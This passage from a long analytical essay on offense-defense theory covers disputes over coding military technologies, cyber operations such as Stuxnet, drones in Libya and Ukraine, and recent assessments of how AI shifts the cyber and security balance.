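The choice of cases is another problem. All three involve states that attacked, but a strong defense should have its greatest effect on states that consider attacking and decide against it. These cases cannot show how often a strong defense prevented an attack.

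Blagden tried to avoid this problem by looking at attacks that leaders postponed. After driving the British army out of France in 1940, Germany wanted to invade Britain but could not gain control of the Channel and the air above it. The Allies discussed landing in France in 1942 and again in 1943, but waited until 1944, when they had built up a much larger force. Germany postponed its 1941 invasion of the Soviet Union from mid-May to late June, which Blagden attributes largely to heavy spring rain that left the ground too wet for tanks.

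In each case the attacker already had a strong motive, and practical difficulties affected when or whether it acted. This is good evidence that leaders consider how hard an attack will be. It is weaker evidence about how wars start, because Germany and Britain were already at war in all three cases. A wet spring also contributed to the 1941 postponement, and weather is not a reason to code the tank differently.

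### New tests on whole eras

Other scholars returned to the question of whether war is more common in offense-dominant eras. Strategic Studies Quarterly reviewed a collection of writings on offense-defense theory in which critics complained that its supporters relied too heavily on the First World War. The collection ends with a quantitative study by the political scientist Karen Ruth Adams, first published in the winter of 2003–04 as *Attack and Conquer?*

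Adams wanted scholars to measure an "offense-defense-deterrence balance," with factors that promote deterrence in their own category. A fortress protects a state by making an attack likely to fail, while a nuclear arsenal protects it through the threat of terrible punishment, even if the attack would succeed. Calling both "defensive" hides this difference, which a coder needs to know to predict whether a state can limit damage to its population.

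The table below applies Adams's distinction to the periods that Van Evera and Fearon coded.

| Period | Van Evera's combined code | Fearon's ranking | Do they conflict? | Effect of a separate deterrence category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1648–1789 | Medium (before 1792) | More defense-dominant than 1815–1913 | Yes, in the order of the two periods | Little, since states usually had to defeat an army before they could punish its country |
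| 1815–1913 | Defenders, except 1856–71; leaders believed in offense after 1890 | More offense-dominant than 1648–1789 | Yes, as above | Little, for the same reason |
| Since 1945 | Defenders | Nuclear weapons favor defense | No | States with survivable nuclear arsenals move from defense to deterrence |

Adams's distinction helps with nuclear weapons but does not help resolve the dispute over the nineteenth century. It also creates a new problem for assigning one code to the whole international system after 1945, because deterrence describes relations between nuclear powers much better than relations between most other states.

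Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney (2005), in *Offense-Defense Theory*, tested statistically whether shifts in the offense-defense balance affect how often states go to war or become involved in militarized disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as fighting. They also tested whether the balance explains conflict better than rival theories do. They used event count models, which estimate how many wars or disputes to expect in a given period under given conditions. These models can test whether a shift toward offense raises the expected number after allowing for other possible causes.

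The results cast doubt on offense-defense theory, while other theories of international relations had important explanatory power. The test is broader than Lieber's study of three wars because it includes years in which few states fought and disputes that never became wars. It also does not rely on one scholar's reading of why a particular government attacked.

However, a result like this can also come from poor measurement. Suppose offensive eras really average 1 war a year and defensive eras 0.5, and both kinds cover the same number of years. If a coder puts a quarter of the years of each kind in the wrong category, the average in the years coded as offensive falls to 0.875 (three-quarters of 1 plus a quarter of 0.5), and the average in the years coded as defensive rises to 0.625. The measured difference is 0.25, half the true one, so a statistical test is more likely to miss it. Since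 scholars disagree about so many eras, errors on this scale are plausible.

A long series of years can also look like more evidence than it is. If the offense-defense balance changes only four times in 180 years, a researcher has 180 annual counts but only five periods to compare. Many other things changed between those periods, including the number of states. Ten states can form 45 pairs, while 100 can form 4,950, so the number of wars may rise because more pairs of states could fight.

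Despite these problems, the study is evidence against the claim by the theory's supporters that the offense-defense balance is a "master key" to war and peace. A cause that powerful should be visible even with imperfect codes. Because of the problems, though, the study does not prove that the ease of attack is irrelevant to war. The results are also weaker evidence on whether the balance matters between particular pairs of states, where Glaser and Kaufmann thought scholars should measure it.

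### Proposals to repair the theory

At a conference at Harvard in September 2000, the political scientist Dan Reiter argued that scholars should abandon offense-defense theory because it lacked empirical support. Lynn-Jones, who attended, proposed instead that scholars stop looking for a single correct definition of the balance. He thought the existing definitions belonged to different theories, and that scholars should choose among them based on what they wanted to explain. For example, a measure of technology alone might help explain broad trends across a system of states.

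Lynn-Jones also suggested turning Van Evera's long list of factors into a theory about one state at a time. A researcher would code how much each factor encouraged that state to expand, then check whether its policies became more aggressive when the incentives grew. This avoids averaging across states in opposite situations, such as an island and a country with open borders. But it does not label an era, and it measures incentives to attack, of which the ease of attacking is only one.

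In 2010 Shiping Tang, a scholar of international relations, separated weapons from military posture, meaning how a state arranges and plans to use its forces. As Blagden summarizes the argument, weapons alone have no objective offense-defense balance, but posture can be offensive or defensive because people have given the weapons a purpose. On this view, it makes sense to ask whether an army has arranged its tanks for an invasion, but not whether the tank itself is offensive. Tang also thought that decisions to go to war depend on what leaders believe about the balance.

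Blagden agrees that no weapon can be coded as offensive or defensive independent of its use, but thinks Tang goes too far in treating the balance as subjective. Leaders can misjudge how hard an attack will be, but physical conditions influence their beliefs and limit what they can achieve. For example, an army cannot cross a sea without boats, even if its commanders believe it can.

Blagden proposes that the offense-defense balance affects whether existing hostility turns into war. Political aims give a state a reason to attack, and the balance affects whether it expects to succeed without unacceptable losses. On this view, Lieber's finding that leaders had political motives is no objection, because war can require both a motive and an opportunity.

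To support this, Blagden shows that some critics of the theory depend on the same idea under other names. Mearsheimer argues that states seek as much power as they can get, so he must explain why Britain and the United States, at the height of their strength, did not try to conquer the other great powers. He answers that armies find it very hard to attack across water. Blagden points out that this is a claim about how technology and geography affect the ease of attack. The money that equips two soldiers to march across a land border might equip only one if he also needs a boat. Aircraft carriers make attacks across water easier, and anti-ship missiles make them harder.

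Mearsheimer likewise thinks war is more likely when a state believes it can win by blitzkrieg. He does not consider this an effect of the offense-defense balance, because Hitler wanted to expand before he had a way to do it. Blagden replies that Hitler's aims explain why Germany wanted to attack, while the prospect of a quick victory helps explain why it thought it could.

This version of the theory is easier to defend but harder to use for coding weapons as offensive or defensive. Blagden includes people's knowledge and skill in his definition of technology and insists on judging it in a particular place. If Germany's success in 1940 came from tanks, training and suitable terrain together, his definition describes the result well but does not show how much the tanks contributed. Glaser and Kaufmann's definition at least lets an analyst change the tanks in a model while keeping everything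 else the same.

### Why the codes conflict

Most of the disagreements have one or two identifiable causes.

| Disputed case | Conflicting codes | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, 1815–1913 | Mostly defense (Van Evera); offense (Fearon) | Definition: one counts alliances and existing forces, the other the length and decisiveness of wars |
| Nuclear weapons | Offense if the test is protecting cities; defense if it is conquest; deterrence as a third category | Definition, and how states deploy them |
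| Trenches, 1914–18 | Defense in battle; help for an invader holding captured land | Level of war |
| Railways | Offense in 1866 and 1870; defense in 1914 | Stage of the campaign, and time since adoption |
| Tanks | Offense in 1940; defense in 1943 and on the Cold War front | Time since adoption, and use |

Disagreements over definition would be the easiest to settle, because coders could state what they are measuring. For disagreements over the level of war, they could code battles, campaigns and whole wars separately.

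Each code needs a date and a note of which countries had the technology, because a technology's effect can change after it is adopted. Tanks in 1940, when Germany used them better than its enemies, are a different case from tanks after both sides have learned to fight them. A code based on the earlier case may be correct for a few years and badly misleading afterward.

The effects of a technology's age and of how armies use it are hard to separate because armies learn as the technology gets older. Kuo's comparison of Britain and Germany helps because both had worked on armored warfare between the wars but organized their tanks differently. Their different results are therefore better evidence for the effect of use than a comparison between 1940 and 1943, because by 1943 Germany's enemies had also had three more years to improve their defenses.

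Even if coders defined the balance in the same way, considered only campaigns, and assumed two equally skilled armies with years of experience, they could still disagree about whether tanks made attacking easier. To find out, they would need to know how the same armies would have fought without tanks, and no war provides that comparison.

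## 2010 to 2026: cyber operations, drones and the war in Ukraine

Historians judged whether railways and tanks favored offense or defense long after the wars in which armies first used them, but scholars have been judging cyberattacks and armed drones while armies are still learning to use them and governments keep much of the evidence secret. Scholars have again reached opposite conclusions about the same technologies, and in one case about the same operation.

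### Cyber operations

In a cyber operation, an attacker enters an opponent's computers to steal information, disrupt the computers or damage the machinery they control. According to *Strategic Impacts of the Cyber Offense/Defense Balance* (Huntley and Shives, 2025), most writers on military strategy until recently assumed that offense dominates in cyber operations. Some warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor." *Roundtable 10-6* (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018) still described offense dominance as the conventional wisdom.

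The usual argument starts from the number of flaws in large computer systems. Suppose a system has 1,000 flaws, and attackers and defenders both search for them at random. If the defenders find and fix 900 and the attackers find only 50, about five of those 50 will probably remain unfixed, and one may be enough to get in.

In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Slayton (2017) argued that such reasoning cannot justify classifying all of cyberspace as offense- or defense-dominant. She found that writers on the subject used three different concepts: the relative cost of offense and defense, what each side gains for its effort, and the advantage of moving first. Levy had complained of much the same confusion in 1984.

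Slayton defined the balance for a particular pair of opponents, as the value of an offensive operation minus its cost, compared with the value of the defense minus its cost. The costs depend mainly on how complicated each side's goals are and how well its organization manages complicated technology. A company that checks its software for common errors before release, scans its network and installs updates promptly can make an intruder's work much harder. In a policy brief, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), Slayton attributes most of the apparent offensive advantage to badly managed defenses and to attackers' fairly simple goals, such as copying files.

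Glaser and Kaufmann leave skill out of their cost ratio, but Slayton makes it central because, she argues, information technology cannot be separated from the skills people need to create, use and repurpose it. A tank still has armor if its crew is incompetent, but a flaw in a program is useless to someone who cannot find it. An analyst who assumed that both sides were as skilled as possible would rule out most of the break-ins that made people think offense was dominant.

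### Two estimates for Stuxnet

Slayton tested the argument on Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. The plant's control systems had no connection to the internet, so the worm's makers designed it to travel on removable media. Once inside, it interfered with the controllers that ran the centrifuges.

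Five years earlier, Malone (2012), a US Army major, had estimated the costs of the same operation in a master's thesis, *Offense-defense balance in cyberspace*, and reached the opposite result.

| | Malone | Slayton |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost to the attackers** | $4.7 million | Hundreds of millions of dollars |
| **Cost to the defender** | $34.3 million | Tens of millions of dollars |
| **Attackers' cost divided by defender's** | About 0.14 | Above 1 |
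| **Which side had to spend less** | Offense | Defense |

They roughly agree about Iran's costs. Their estimates of the attackers' costs differ by a factor of at least 20, and this difference alone reverses the coding of the case as offense- or defense-dominant.

Malone assumed ten people working for four years at average American government pay, which came to $3.5 million. He added one centrifuge for testing and a share of the agency's computer costs, then raised the total by 25 percent for secrecy. Slayton thinks the greatest expense was intelligence. Engineers pass on much of what they know about running such a plant without writing it down, so hackers cannot steal it from a computer. The attackers needed spies, nuclear engineers and people who understood how Iran controlled the pressure in its centrifuges. Malone's figure includes no separate sum for any of this, so it is almost certainly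 too low.

His figure for Iran also depends on what he counted. Malone averaged three rough estimates of Iran's nuclear budget, which gave about $440 million a year. He assumed that Iran spent 7.8 percent of it on security, the same share as the agency that runs the American nuclear weapons program. That share covers physical protection as well as computer security, and Malone included both because physical barriers helped keep outsiders away from the plant's computers.

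The American agency spent about 0.26 percent of its budget on information security. Applying that share to Iran gives $1.1 million a year, or $4.5 million over the four years that Malone's team worked, which is about what he thought the attackers spent. A coder could therefore find a large offensive advantage or none in the same thesis, depending on whether they count guards as cyber defense.

Malone's other case, the 2007 attacks on Estonia, shows how much the result depends on which spending is compared. He estimated that the attackers paid $72,000 to rent networks of hijacked computers for one campaign, while the Estonian government and five companies spent $30.5 million on a year of computer security, a ratio of 1 to 424. But the defenders' spending also protected them against every other attacker that year. Huntley and Shives later reported Malone's ratio as 1 to 4.3, a gap about a hundredth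 as large.

Slayton's figures are also wide ranges. "Hundreds of millions" of dollars for the attack and "tens of millions" for the defense could mean $100 million against $90 million, a ratio of 1.1, or $900 million against $10 million, a ratio of 90. In *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), she called the figures order-of-magnitude estimates and said she had made them largely to show how uncertain any such estimate must be. They support the claim that this attack cost more than the defense against it, but they don't show by how much.

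### What Stuxnet can stand for

In *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, a review of Slayton's article, Valeriano (2017) welcomed its challenge to the idea of offense dominance but thought Stuxnet was probably an outlier. Natanz was a hardened, isolated target, and its protection was fairly cheap. He also thought researchers could get better evidence from public records of break-ins and from war games.

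Slayton replied that an influential case can be worth studying even if it is unusual. Stuxnet was influential. Jon Lindsay and Thomas Rid had cited it as evidence that cyberattacks are difficult, while Lucas Kello and Gary McGraw had cited it as evidence that they are easy. She was also skeptical of the proposed data, because successful intruders rarely reveal how many times they failed first, and those failures are part of the cost. When she asked an organizer of the National Security Agency's annual cyber defense exercise how many attempts a successful break-in took, he said they did not keep count because recording each attempt would distract the people making it.

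This exchange does not settle whether the average cyberattack favors offense or defense. Stuxnet, the attack on a centrifuge plant, shows that precise physical sabotage can be expensive, but it is weak evidence about the cost of stealing email. In the 2018 discussion, Kollars similarly contrasts Stuxnet, which only a state could have produced, with an October 2016 attack that used tens of thousands of hijacked cameras and other household devices to disrupt thousands of companies' online services. The journalist Brian Krebs traced the software behind the 2016 attack to a fight over customers who played the video game Minecraft.

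Counting an operation's value as well as its cost can also change how it is coded. Slayton estimates that both sides valued Iran's nuclear program at about $10 billion a year, judging partly by the revenue that the United States and Iran had given up over it. Stuxnet delayed the program by less than three months. If the value accrued evenly over the year, the delay was worth at most $2.5 billion, which is several times what the attackers probably spent. So although the operation favored the defender on cost alone, it could still have been worth more to the attackers than it cost them, which is why Slayton doubts that leaders on either side gave much attention to cost.

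Her definition therefore shares a weakness with Gilpin's comparison of cost and value. The balance would shift if Iran's rivals cared half as much about its nuclear program, even with no change in anyone's computers.

The dispute about Stuxnet is partly factual, since full American and Israeli accounts would largely settle how much the attackers spent. The broader dispute about cyberspace is mainly about definitions, because writers who call offense dominant often count break-ins, while Slayton asks what the break-ins achieved. Schneier (2017), in *Attack vs. Defense in Nation-State Cyber Operations*, accepts that attack is generally easier online but thinks government operations are more evenly balanced, because finding and exploiting a flaw is only part of the work. Long (2017) also argues that the balance varies with the target.

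*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reports that scholars lean toward the view that offense has the advantage in cyberspace but still have not reached a consensus. The paper leaves that question open and examines only which way AI will shift the current balance.

### Drones and air defenses

People who think drones favor attackers usually argue that radars should struggle to detect them, because drones are small and can fly low and slowly. Many also expect drones to make fighting at close range unnecessary and to help weak states, because they cost less than fighter aircraft. Commentators saw confirmation in 2020, when Azerbaijan used drones extensively in its victory over Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh, and one called drones a "magic bullet."

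In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), Calcara, Gilli and colleagues tested these claims against the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. They extended Biddle's theory of force employment to the air. Since the 1960s, they argue, missiles and sensors have made the sky so dangerous that both aircraft and air defenses must hide from the enemy while trying to find it. A radar that searches for aircraft also reveals its own position, so its operators need training, other sensors and protection against jamming. They conclude that skill matters in the air as it does on land, but depends much more on technology.

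Their Libyan case covers the fight for Tripoli in 2019–20. Khalifa Haftar's army, which controlled the east, attacked the capital, and the internationally recognized government defended it. Both sides flew foreign drones, and observers recorded more than 1,040 drone strikes between April and November 2019.

At first, Haftar's forces had Russian-made Pantsir air defense systems and shot down the government's drones until the government had to stop flying them. In November 2019, Turkey gave the government better anti-aircraft missiles and radar jammers. The missiles repeatedly shot down Haftar's drones, while the jamming blinded his air defenses and let government drones fly again. In May 2020, Haftar's crews turned off their radars, aimed with cameras and shot down several more drones, but by then his side was losing the campaign. Over the whole period, the government lost 22 of its 24 drones,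 and Haftar's side lost between a third and a half of its own.

This sequence is good evidence that a drone's success depends on the defenses it meets. The loss figures are weaker evidence, because most of the government's drone losses came in the months when it was winning. According to the crash records that Calcara and colleagues cite, it lost up to six drones in 2019 and sixteen in the first half of 2020. An army may accept drone losses that would ruin an ordinary air force, because a drone carries no pilot.

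The same losses could look like an offensive success if measured by a cost ratio. According to unconfirmed reports, the government's drones destroyed at least 20 Pantsir systems. If a drone cost $5 million and a Pantsir $15 million, losing 22 drones to destroy 20 Pantsirs would cost the government $110 million and its enemy $300 million. Calcara and colleagues asked whether drones could get through air defenses, not whether sending them was worth the price.

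The campaign also shows that "offense" can mean different things at different levels of war. A drone that enters enemy airspace is attacking, but the side whose drones recovered in early 2020 was defending its capital. If those drones helped break the siege, they helped the strategic defender. Calcara and colleagues attribute the outcome largely to Turkey's wider intervention, which also brought in thousands of Syrian mercenaries.

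### Why small size helps less than it seems to

In a second article, *Will the Drone Always Get Through?* (2022), four of the same five researchers used radar engineering to examine the detection claim. They found that a drone's small size reduces the distance at which radar can detect it by less than people assume. That distance is proportional to the fourth root of the strength of the target's reflection. If a drone reflects one-sixteenth as much as a larger aircraft, a radar that detects the aircraft at 200 kilometers detects the drone at 100.

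Radars often filter out slow objects because birds and weather would otherwise fill the screen, but engineers can change the filter. Flying low helps drones avoid radar because the earth curves away beneath the beam. A radar ten meters above level ground can detect a drone flying at 100 meters from about 55 kilometers away. The same radar on a 400-meter hill could detect it from about 125 kilometers. Defenders can also put radars on masts or aircraft.

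Unlike battle records, this method separates what a drone can do from how well a particular army used it. But the finding applies to countries with modern, connected air defenses. A drone could still get past older systems with untrained crews. People who call drones offensive often have such opponents in mind, while Calcara and colleagues assume a capable one. The two sides disagree about how well air defenses detect drones and about which attacker and defender to judge the technology by.

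The war in Nagorno-Karabakh is a poor guide to wars between evenly matched opponents, because Azerbaijan was stronger than Armenia even without its drones and had Turkish help with surveillance and jamming. Defence Industry Europe's *Drone warfare*, a summary of the research, says that drones were effective in the three wars only when skilled, well-equipped forces used them against much weaker enemies. By Fearon's test, such victories show an advantage in power and cannot by themselves show that drones made attacking easier than defending.

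The engineering study also considers only drones weighing more than 600 kilograms at takeoff. The researchers excluded the smallest drones because their short range and light loads limited them, at most, to tactical effects. In July 2022, they applied their argument about larger drones to the war in Ukraine in *Air Defense and the Limits of Drone Technology*, but small drones soon became the more important test there.

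### Codes for the war in Ukraine

A year after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, commentators were comparing the war to the Western Front. Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution told The Washington Times (2023) that it looked more like the First World War than futuristic combat, with artillery barrages and trenches still dominating. Others thought new technology had caused the deadlock. As Biddle summarizes their view, constant surveillance and newly lethal weapons had made tanks obsolete and large offensives impractical.

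Biddle (2023) disputed this in *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine*, arguing that the results were mostly not new, even if the tools sometimes were. *Back In the Trenches*, the longer article behind that piece, argued that each army had adapted to the other's weapons, which reduced their net effect. In his account, attackers broke through where the defense was shallow and badly prepared, and stalled where it was deep and had reserves. The major offensives of the war's first years fit this pattern fairly well, as does one that came after he wrote.

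| Attack | Defense | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Russia in southern Ukraine, early 2022 | Thin and poorly prepared | Russian troops took Kherson within a week |
| Ukraine in the Kharkiv region, September 2022 | Few troops and little depth | Ukraine retook several thousand square kilometers in about two weeks |
| Ukraine in the Zaporizhzhia region, from June 2023 | Wide minefields and several prepared lines | Ukraine advanced roughly ten kilometers over several months |
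| Ukraine in Russia's Kursk region, August 2024 | Lightly guarded border | Ukraine took hundreds of square kilometers within days but lost most of them by the next spring |

A scholar who looked only at the Kharkiv offensive might classify the war as offense-dominant, while one who looked only at the summer of 2023 would call it defense-dominant. Both armies had drones, satellites and precise artillery in both campaigns, so the presence of these technologies alone cannot explain the difference.

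The table does not separate the effect of tactics from other changes, however. Russia called up about 300,000 reservists after its defeat near Kharkiv, so in 2023 it had more troops to hold the line and more time to dig. Glaser and Kaufmann would count the denser front as a change in force size, not in tactics. There were also far more mines. Biddle's explanation fits the results, but part of the effect he attributes to preparation could come from the larger numbers of troops and mines.

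### Drones in large numbers

Small drones came into much wider use after Biddle's article appeared. Tsiporah Fried, writing after Ukraine's drone strikes on Russian air bases in June 2025, gives an estimate of 10,000 drones used per day and calls the change a tactical revolution. That would be about eight drones per kilometer per day if they were spread evenly over a front of about 1,200 kilometers. Many carry explosives and a camera that lets the pilot steer them into a single vehicle or soldier.

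Such drones can easily find soldiers who gather for an assault, so by 2025 Russian troops often advanced in groups of only a few, on foot or on motorcycles. Russia took less than one percent of Ukraine's territory that year and lost a very large number of soldiers doing so. A scholar using Fearon's measure, the speed and decisiveness of the fighting, would code 2025 as clearly defense-dominant.

But drones also attack defenders. The U.S. Army War College's *Drones and the Changing Character of War* points out that an army needs concentrated forces both to take a position and to hold it, and that cheap drones kill those forces in either case. Troops therefore have to stay spread out except when they gather briefly to attack.

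This helps whichever side loses a smaller share of its soldiers to drones. Suppose attackers need three soldiers for every defender when they reach the position. If drones kill or wound a share *a* of the attackers and a share *d* of the defenders before then, the attackers must start with 3 × (1 − *d*) / (1 − *a*) soldiers for each original defender.

| Attackers lost before the assault | Defenders lost before the assault | Attackers needed per original defender |
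|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3 |
| 50% | 20% | 4.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 3 |
| 50% | 60% | 2.4 |

Defenders in dugouts are harder to hit than attackers crossing a field, so the second row is plausible for the assault itself. Over several weeks, though, drones can also strike the vehicles that bring the defenders food, ammunition and replacements. A coder assessing a single assault could see a defensive advantage, while one assessing the whole campaign would see the defenders slowly losing their ability to hold their position.

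Countermeasures make any such code short-lived. CNAS (2024) reported that jamming was the most effective way to stop drones, and that both armies were also trying wire nets, drones that attack other drones, and strikes on the pilots. Soon afterward, both began to fly drones connected to their pilots by fiber-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. An early 2024 estimate of drones' effect was therefore out of date within about a year.

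Some analysts still doubt that drones explain the stalemate. One assessment in War on the Rocks describes drones mainly as substitutes for capabilities the armies lack and says they have produced stalemate instead of decisive maneuver. An army with enough artillery shells, or with control of the air, might use drones differently. The war cannot show whether such an army would break through, because neither side has controlled the air over the front. A code based on Ukraine thus applies most directly to wars in which both armies have many drones and neither controls the air.

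Fried and War on the Rocks disagree less than their wording suggests. Fried calls the revolution tactical, and a weapon can transform how soldiers fight without letting either army win a campaign. Biddle disagrees more substantially with those who think technology has ended large offensives, because they expect different results from a well-prepared attack. That disagreement also depends on the period considered. Biddle's evidence from 2022 and 2023 is strong against the claim that drones had already made such attacks impossible, but it cannot rule out that such attacks became much harder once armies had thousands of drones to use each day.

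Biddle wrote in 2004 that a technology would overturn his theory if it could reliably destroy even well-hidden targets. Small drones have come closer to this than earlier weapons, though bad weather, tree cover and deep shelters still limit them. The tiny assault groups of 2025 are an extreme form of the dispersion he described. They sometimes got through, which supports his theory, but they gained so little ground that the evidence also supports his critics.

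Even if scholars agreed to classify the war as defense-dominant, that would not mean it favored Ukraine. Russia still held about a fifth of the country at the end of 2025. Drones and minefields slowed Russia's attacks, but they also protected the land it had taken.

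## 2019 to 2026: ranking AI technologies before they are deployed

Armies had used drones for years before scholars argued over whether drones favored attackers or defenders. People who want to steer AI need to answer the same question sooner, while a developer can still decide whether to release a system and to whom. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked how the balance changes when attackers and defenders both invest more. They expected AI to act much like extra investment in some conflicts. For example, a program that finds software flaws ten times as fast has roughly the same effect as ten times as many people looking for them.

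### How the balance changes as investment grows

Garfinkel and Dafoe define an offense-defense balance for one objective, one form of conflict and one set of actors. They start from a contest success function, F(A, D), which gives the attacker's expected success when the attacker invests A and the defender invests D. From it they derive two measures. One is D divided by the smallest A that brings the attacker a chosen level of success, which is the inverse of Glaser and Kaufmann's cost ratio. The other is the attacker's expected success at a fixed ratio of the two investments, such as one to one.

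Both measures can change as the two sides spend more. Lynn-Jones once illustrated the balance with a state that needs $3 million of forces to defeat $1 million of defenses. The same state might need more or less than $6 million to defeat $2 million of defenses.

Their model of an invasion shows why. Suppose a front has ten points, each with room for 10,000 attackers, and attackers lose two soldiers for every defender at a point they break through. The defenders don't know where the attack will come, so they spread out evenly, while the attackers fill as many points as they can. If each army has 10,000 soldiers, the attackers meet 1,000 defenders at one point, and 8,000 attackers get through. With 20,000 on each side, 12,000 get through. With 40,000 the number falls back to 8,000, and with 50,000 nobody gets through. As both armies grow, the attackers can exploit more gaps at first, but eventually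 the defenders have enough soldiers to close them.

The model of cyberattacks follows the same pattern. A zero-day is a software flaw that the attacker knows about and the defender does not. If a system has N flaws, and the attacker finds A of them while the defender independently finds D, the attacker can expect to have A × (N − D) / N zero-days. The table shows the results for a system with 100 flaws.

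| Flaws the defender finds | Zero-days for an attacker who finds as many | Flaws an attacker must find to expect one zero-day | Attacker's effort divided by defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.1 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 25 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 99 | 1 | 100 | 1.01 |

Once the search finds more than 50 of the 100 flaws, each further improvement helps the defender more. But an attacker who wants only one zero-day still needs less effort than the defender until the defender has found about 99 of them. A rater could therefore correctly say both that better search tools are shifting the balance toward defense and that attack still takes much less effort.

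Garfinkel and Dafoe do not expect every technology to follow this pattern. If a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 50 percent chance of hitting, a quarter of the missiles get through. If both sides then spend ten times as much, so that 200 missiles arrive instead of 20, the ship takes 50 hits instead of five. More spending on both sides would eventually favor the ship only if it could fill the air with interceptors, which Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt because the interceptors would get in each other's way. They think swarms of defensive drones might be able to fill the air, since drones can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn.

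They called the short-term effect of automated bug-finding ambiguous. More searching may help attackers at first, but if both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders. In the table row where each side finds 50 flaws, complete overlap would reduce the attacker's 25 zero-days to none. They thought the balance would clearly favor defense in the long run if defenders could find most of the flaws in their systems faster than programmers added new ones.

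In the model, a flaw is harmless once the defender finds it. In practice, someone has to write a fix, and everyone who uses the software has to install it.

### Proposals to favor defensive technology

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. Jonas Sandbrink and several colleagues, including Dafoe, turned this into a principle for governments and research funders in 2022. They distinguished inventions that make a risky technology safer from those that defend against its effects and those that replace it.

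Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a related proposal in 2023 called defensive accelerationism, or d/acc. He wanted faster progress in technologies that protect people without giving any central authority more control, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and secure software. He also distinguished cases where reasonable people agree who the attacker is, such as theft from someone's computer, from disputes about misinformation, where people disagree about this. A rater who must first decide who the attacker is will bring politics into the rating, as the delegations did in Geneva.

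These proposals work only if someone can tell which technologies are defensive. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* argues that asking whether the balance favors offense or defense overall is probably not very useful, because the goal is to shift it toward defense either way. For a decision about a single tool, it may be enough to know which way the tool would shift the balance. A funder who can afford only three of twenty projects also needs to know which ones would shift it most.

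In some models, a shift toward defense can leave states worse off. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, states do worst in the middle of the offense-defense scale, because they have to arm heavily to deter attacks and the wars they do fight are large. When offense is very strong, war is more likely but smaller and quicker, so a technology that moved states from that extreme to the middle could harm them. This reasoning applies to states that deter each other with arms. It has little bearing on a hospital defending itself against a criminal gang, because the hospital does not protect itself by threatening to attack.

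The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI built to counter threats may also speed up offensive capabilities and shift the balance in unpredictable ways. It cites a study suggesting that offense already has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. One reason, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), is that even a very capable model for predicting the behavior of proteins might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker model, in which case being ahead in AI would not be enough to protect the defender.

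### What recent assessments measure

Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, replaced the pair of opponents with society as a whole, because the release of an advanced AI model can affect everyone. They ask whether the model's uses put society at risk or protect it, and name six influences on the answer:

- what the system can do
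- who can use it
- how easily people can modify it
- how its developers release it
- what safeguards it has
- the social and political setting

Several of these influences can help both attackers and defenders. An openly available model gives small hospitals a tool they could not otherwise afford, but it gives the same tool to people who attack hospitals. Treating society as one defender also hides the difference between a small hospital and a large technology company, which comparing particular opponents would reveal. But Corsi and colleagues allow that one system can favor offense in one domain and defense in another, so their approach does not require a single label for each model.

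Most recent assessments concern cyber operations. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) summarizes the usual reasons for expecting AI to help attackers. Attackers need only one method that works, while defenders have to stop every method. Attackers can rerun an unreliable AI agent until it succeeds, but one bad change by a defender's agent may shut down a service people depend on. Repairs also cost more than attacks and take longer to reach every machine.

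The paper then tests the claim in contests where AI agents attack other teams' computers and defend their own. When a defense counted as successful only if it kept the service running, the agents' success at defending did not differ significantly from their success at breaking in. The same was true under a stricter standard. These results don't establish that the two sides are equal, and real opponents rarely face the same limits, as teams in a contest do. But the contests show how much classification as offense- or defense-dominant depends on what counts as a successful defense.

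*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) accepts that AI agents will probably help attackers more than defenders, and concludes that defenders should build agents that attack. Companies already hire people to break into their systems and report how they did it. A rater could call such agents offensive because of what they do or defensive because of their purpose.

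*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) examines the relative speed of attackers and defenders. An attacker usually has to get past several defenses undetected. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are ten defenses and the attacker has an even chance of passing each one. About one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. If slower detection raises the chance at each defense to two in three, about one in 58 succeeds, which has the same effect as making eighteen times as many attempts. A rater would need to know how AI changes the two sides' relative speed, which the paper describes as hard to predict. Attackers often work slowly to avoid setting off alarms, and defenders can slow them further, for example by requiring human approval for large transfers.

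*One does not simply defend agentically*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in September 2026, argues that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. Its author, Dave Chismon, expected AI-enabled attacks to grow as automated defenses struggled to keep up, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). But Martin also reports that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, while nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

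A month later, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* described a "defender's window", a limited time in which defenders can use advanced AI before strong offensive capabilities become widely available. OpenAI sells advanced AI, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

| Assessment | What counts as an advantage | Whose defense | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corsi and colleagues | Protecting society or putting it at risk | Society as a whole | Offensive uses are often easier, but the balance varies by domain |
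| *Cybersecurity AI* | Breaking in, or keeping a service secure and running | Agents competing under the same limits | No significant difference under strict standards |
| NCSC | How freely each side can put AI to work | Organizations that run computer systems | Attackers |
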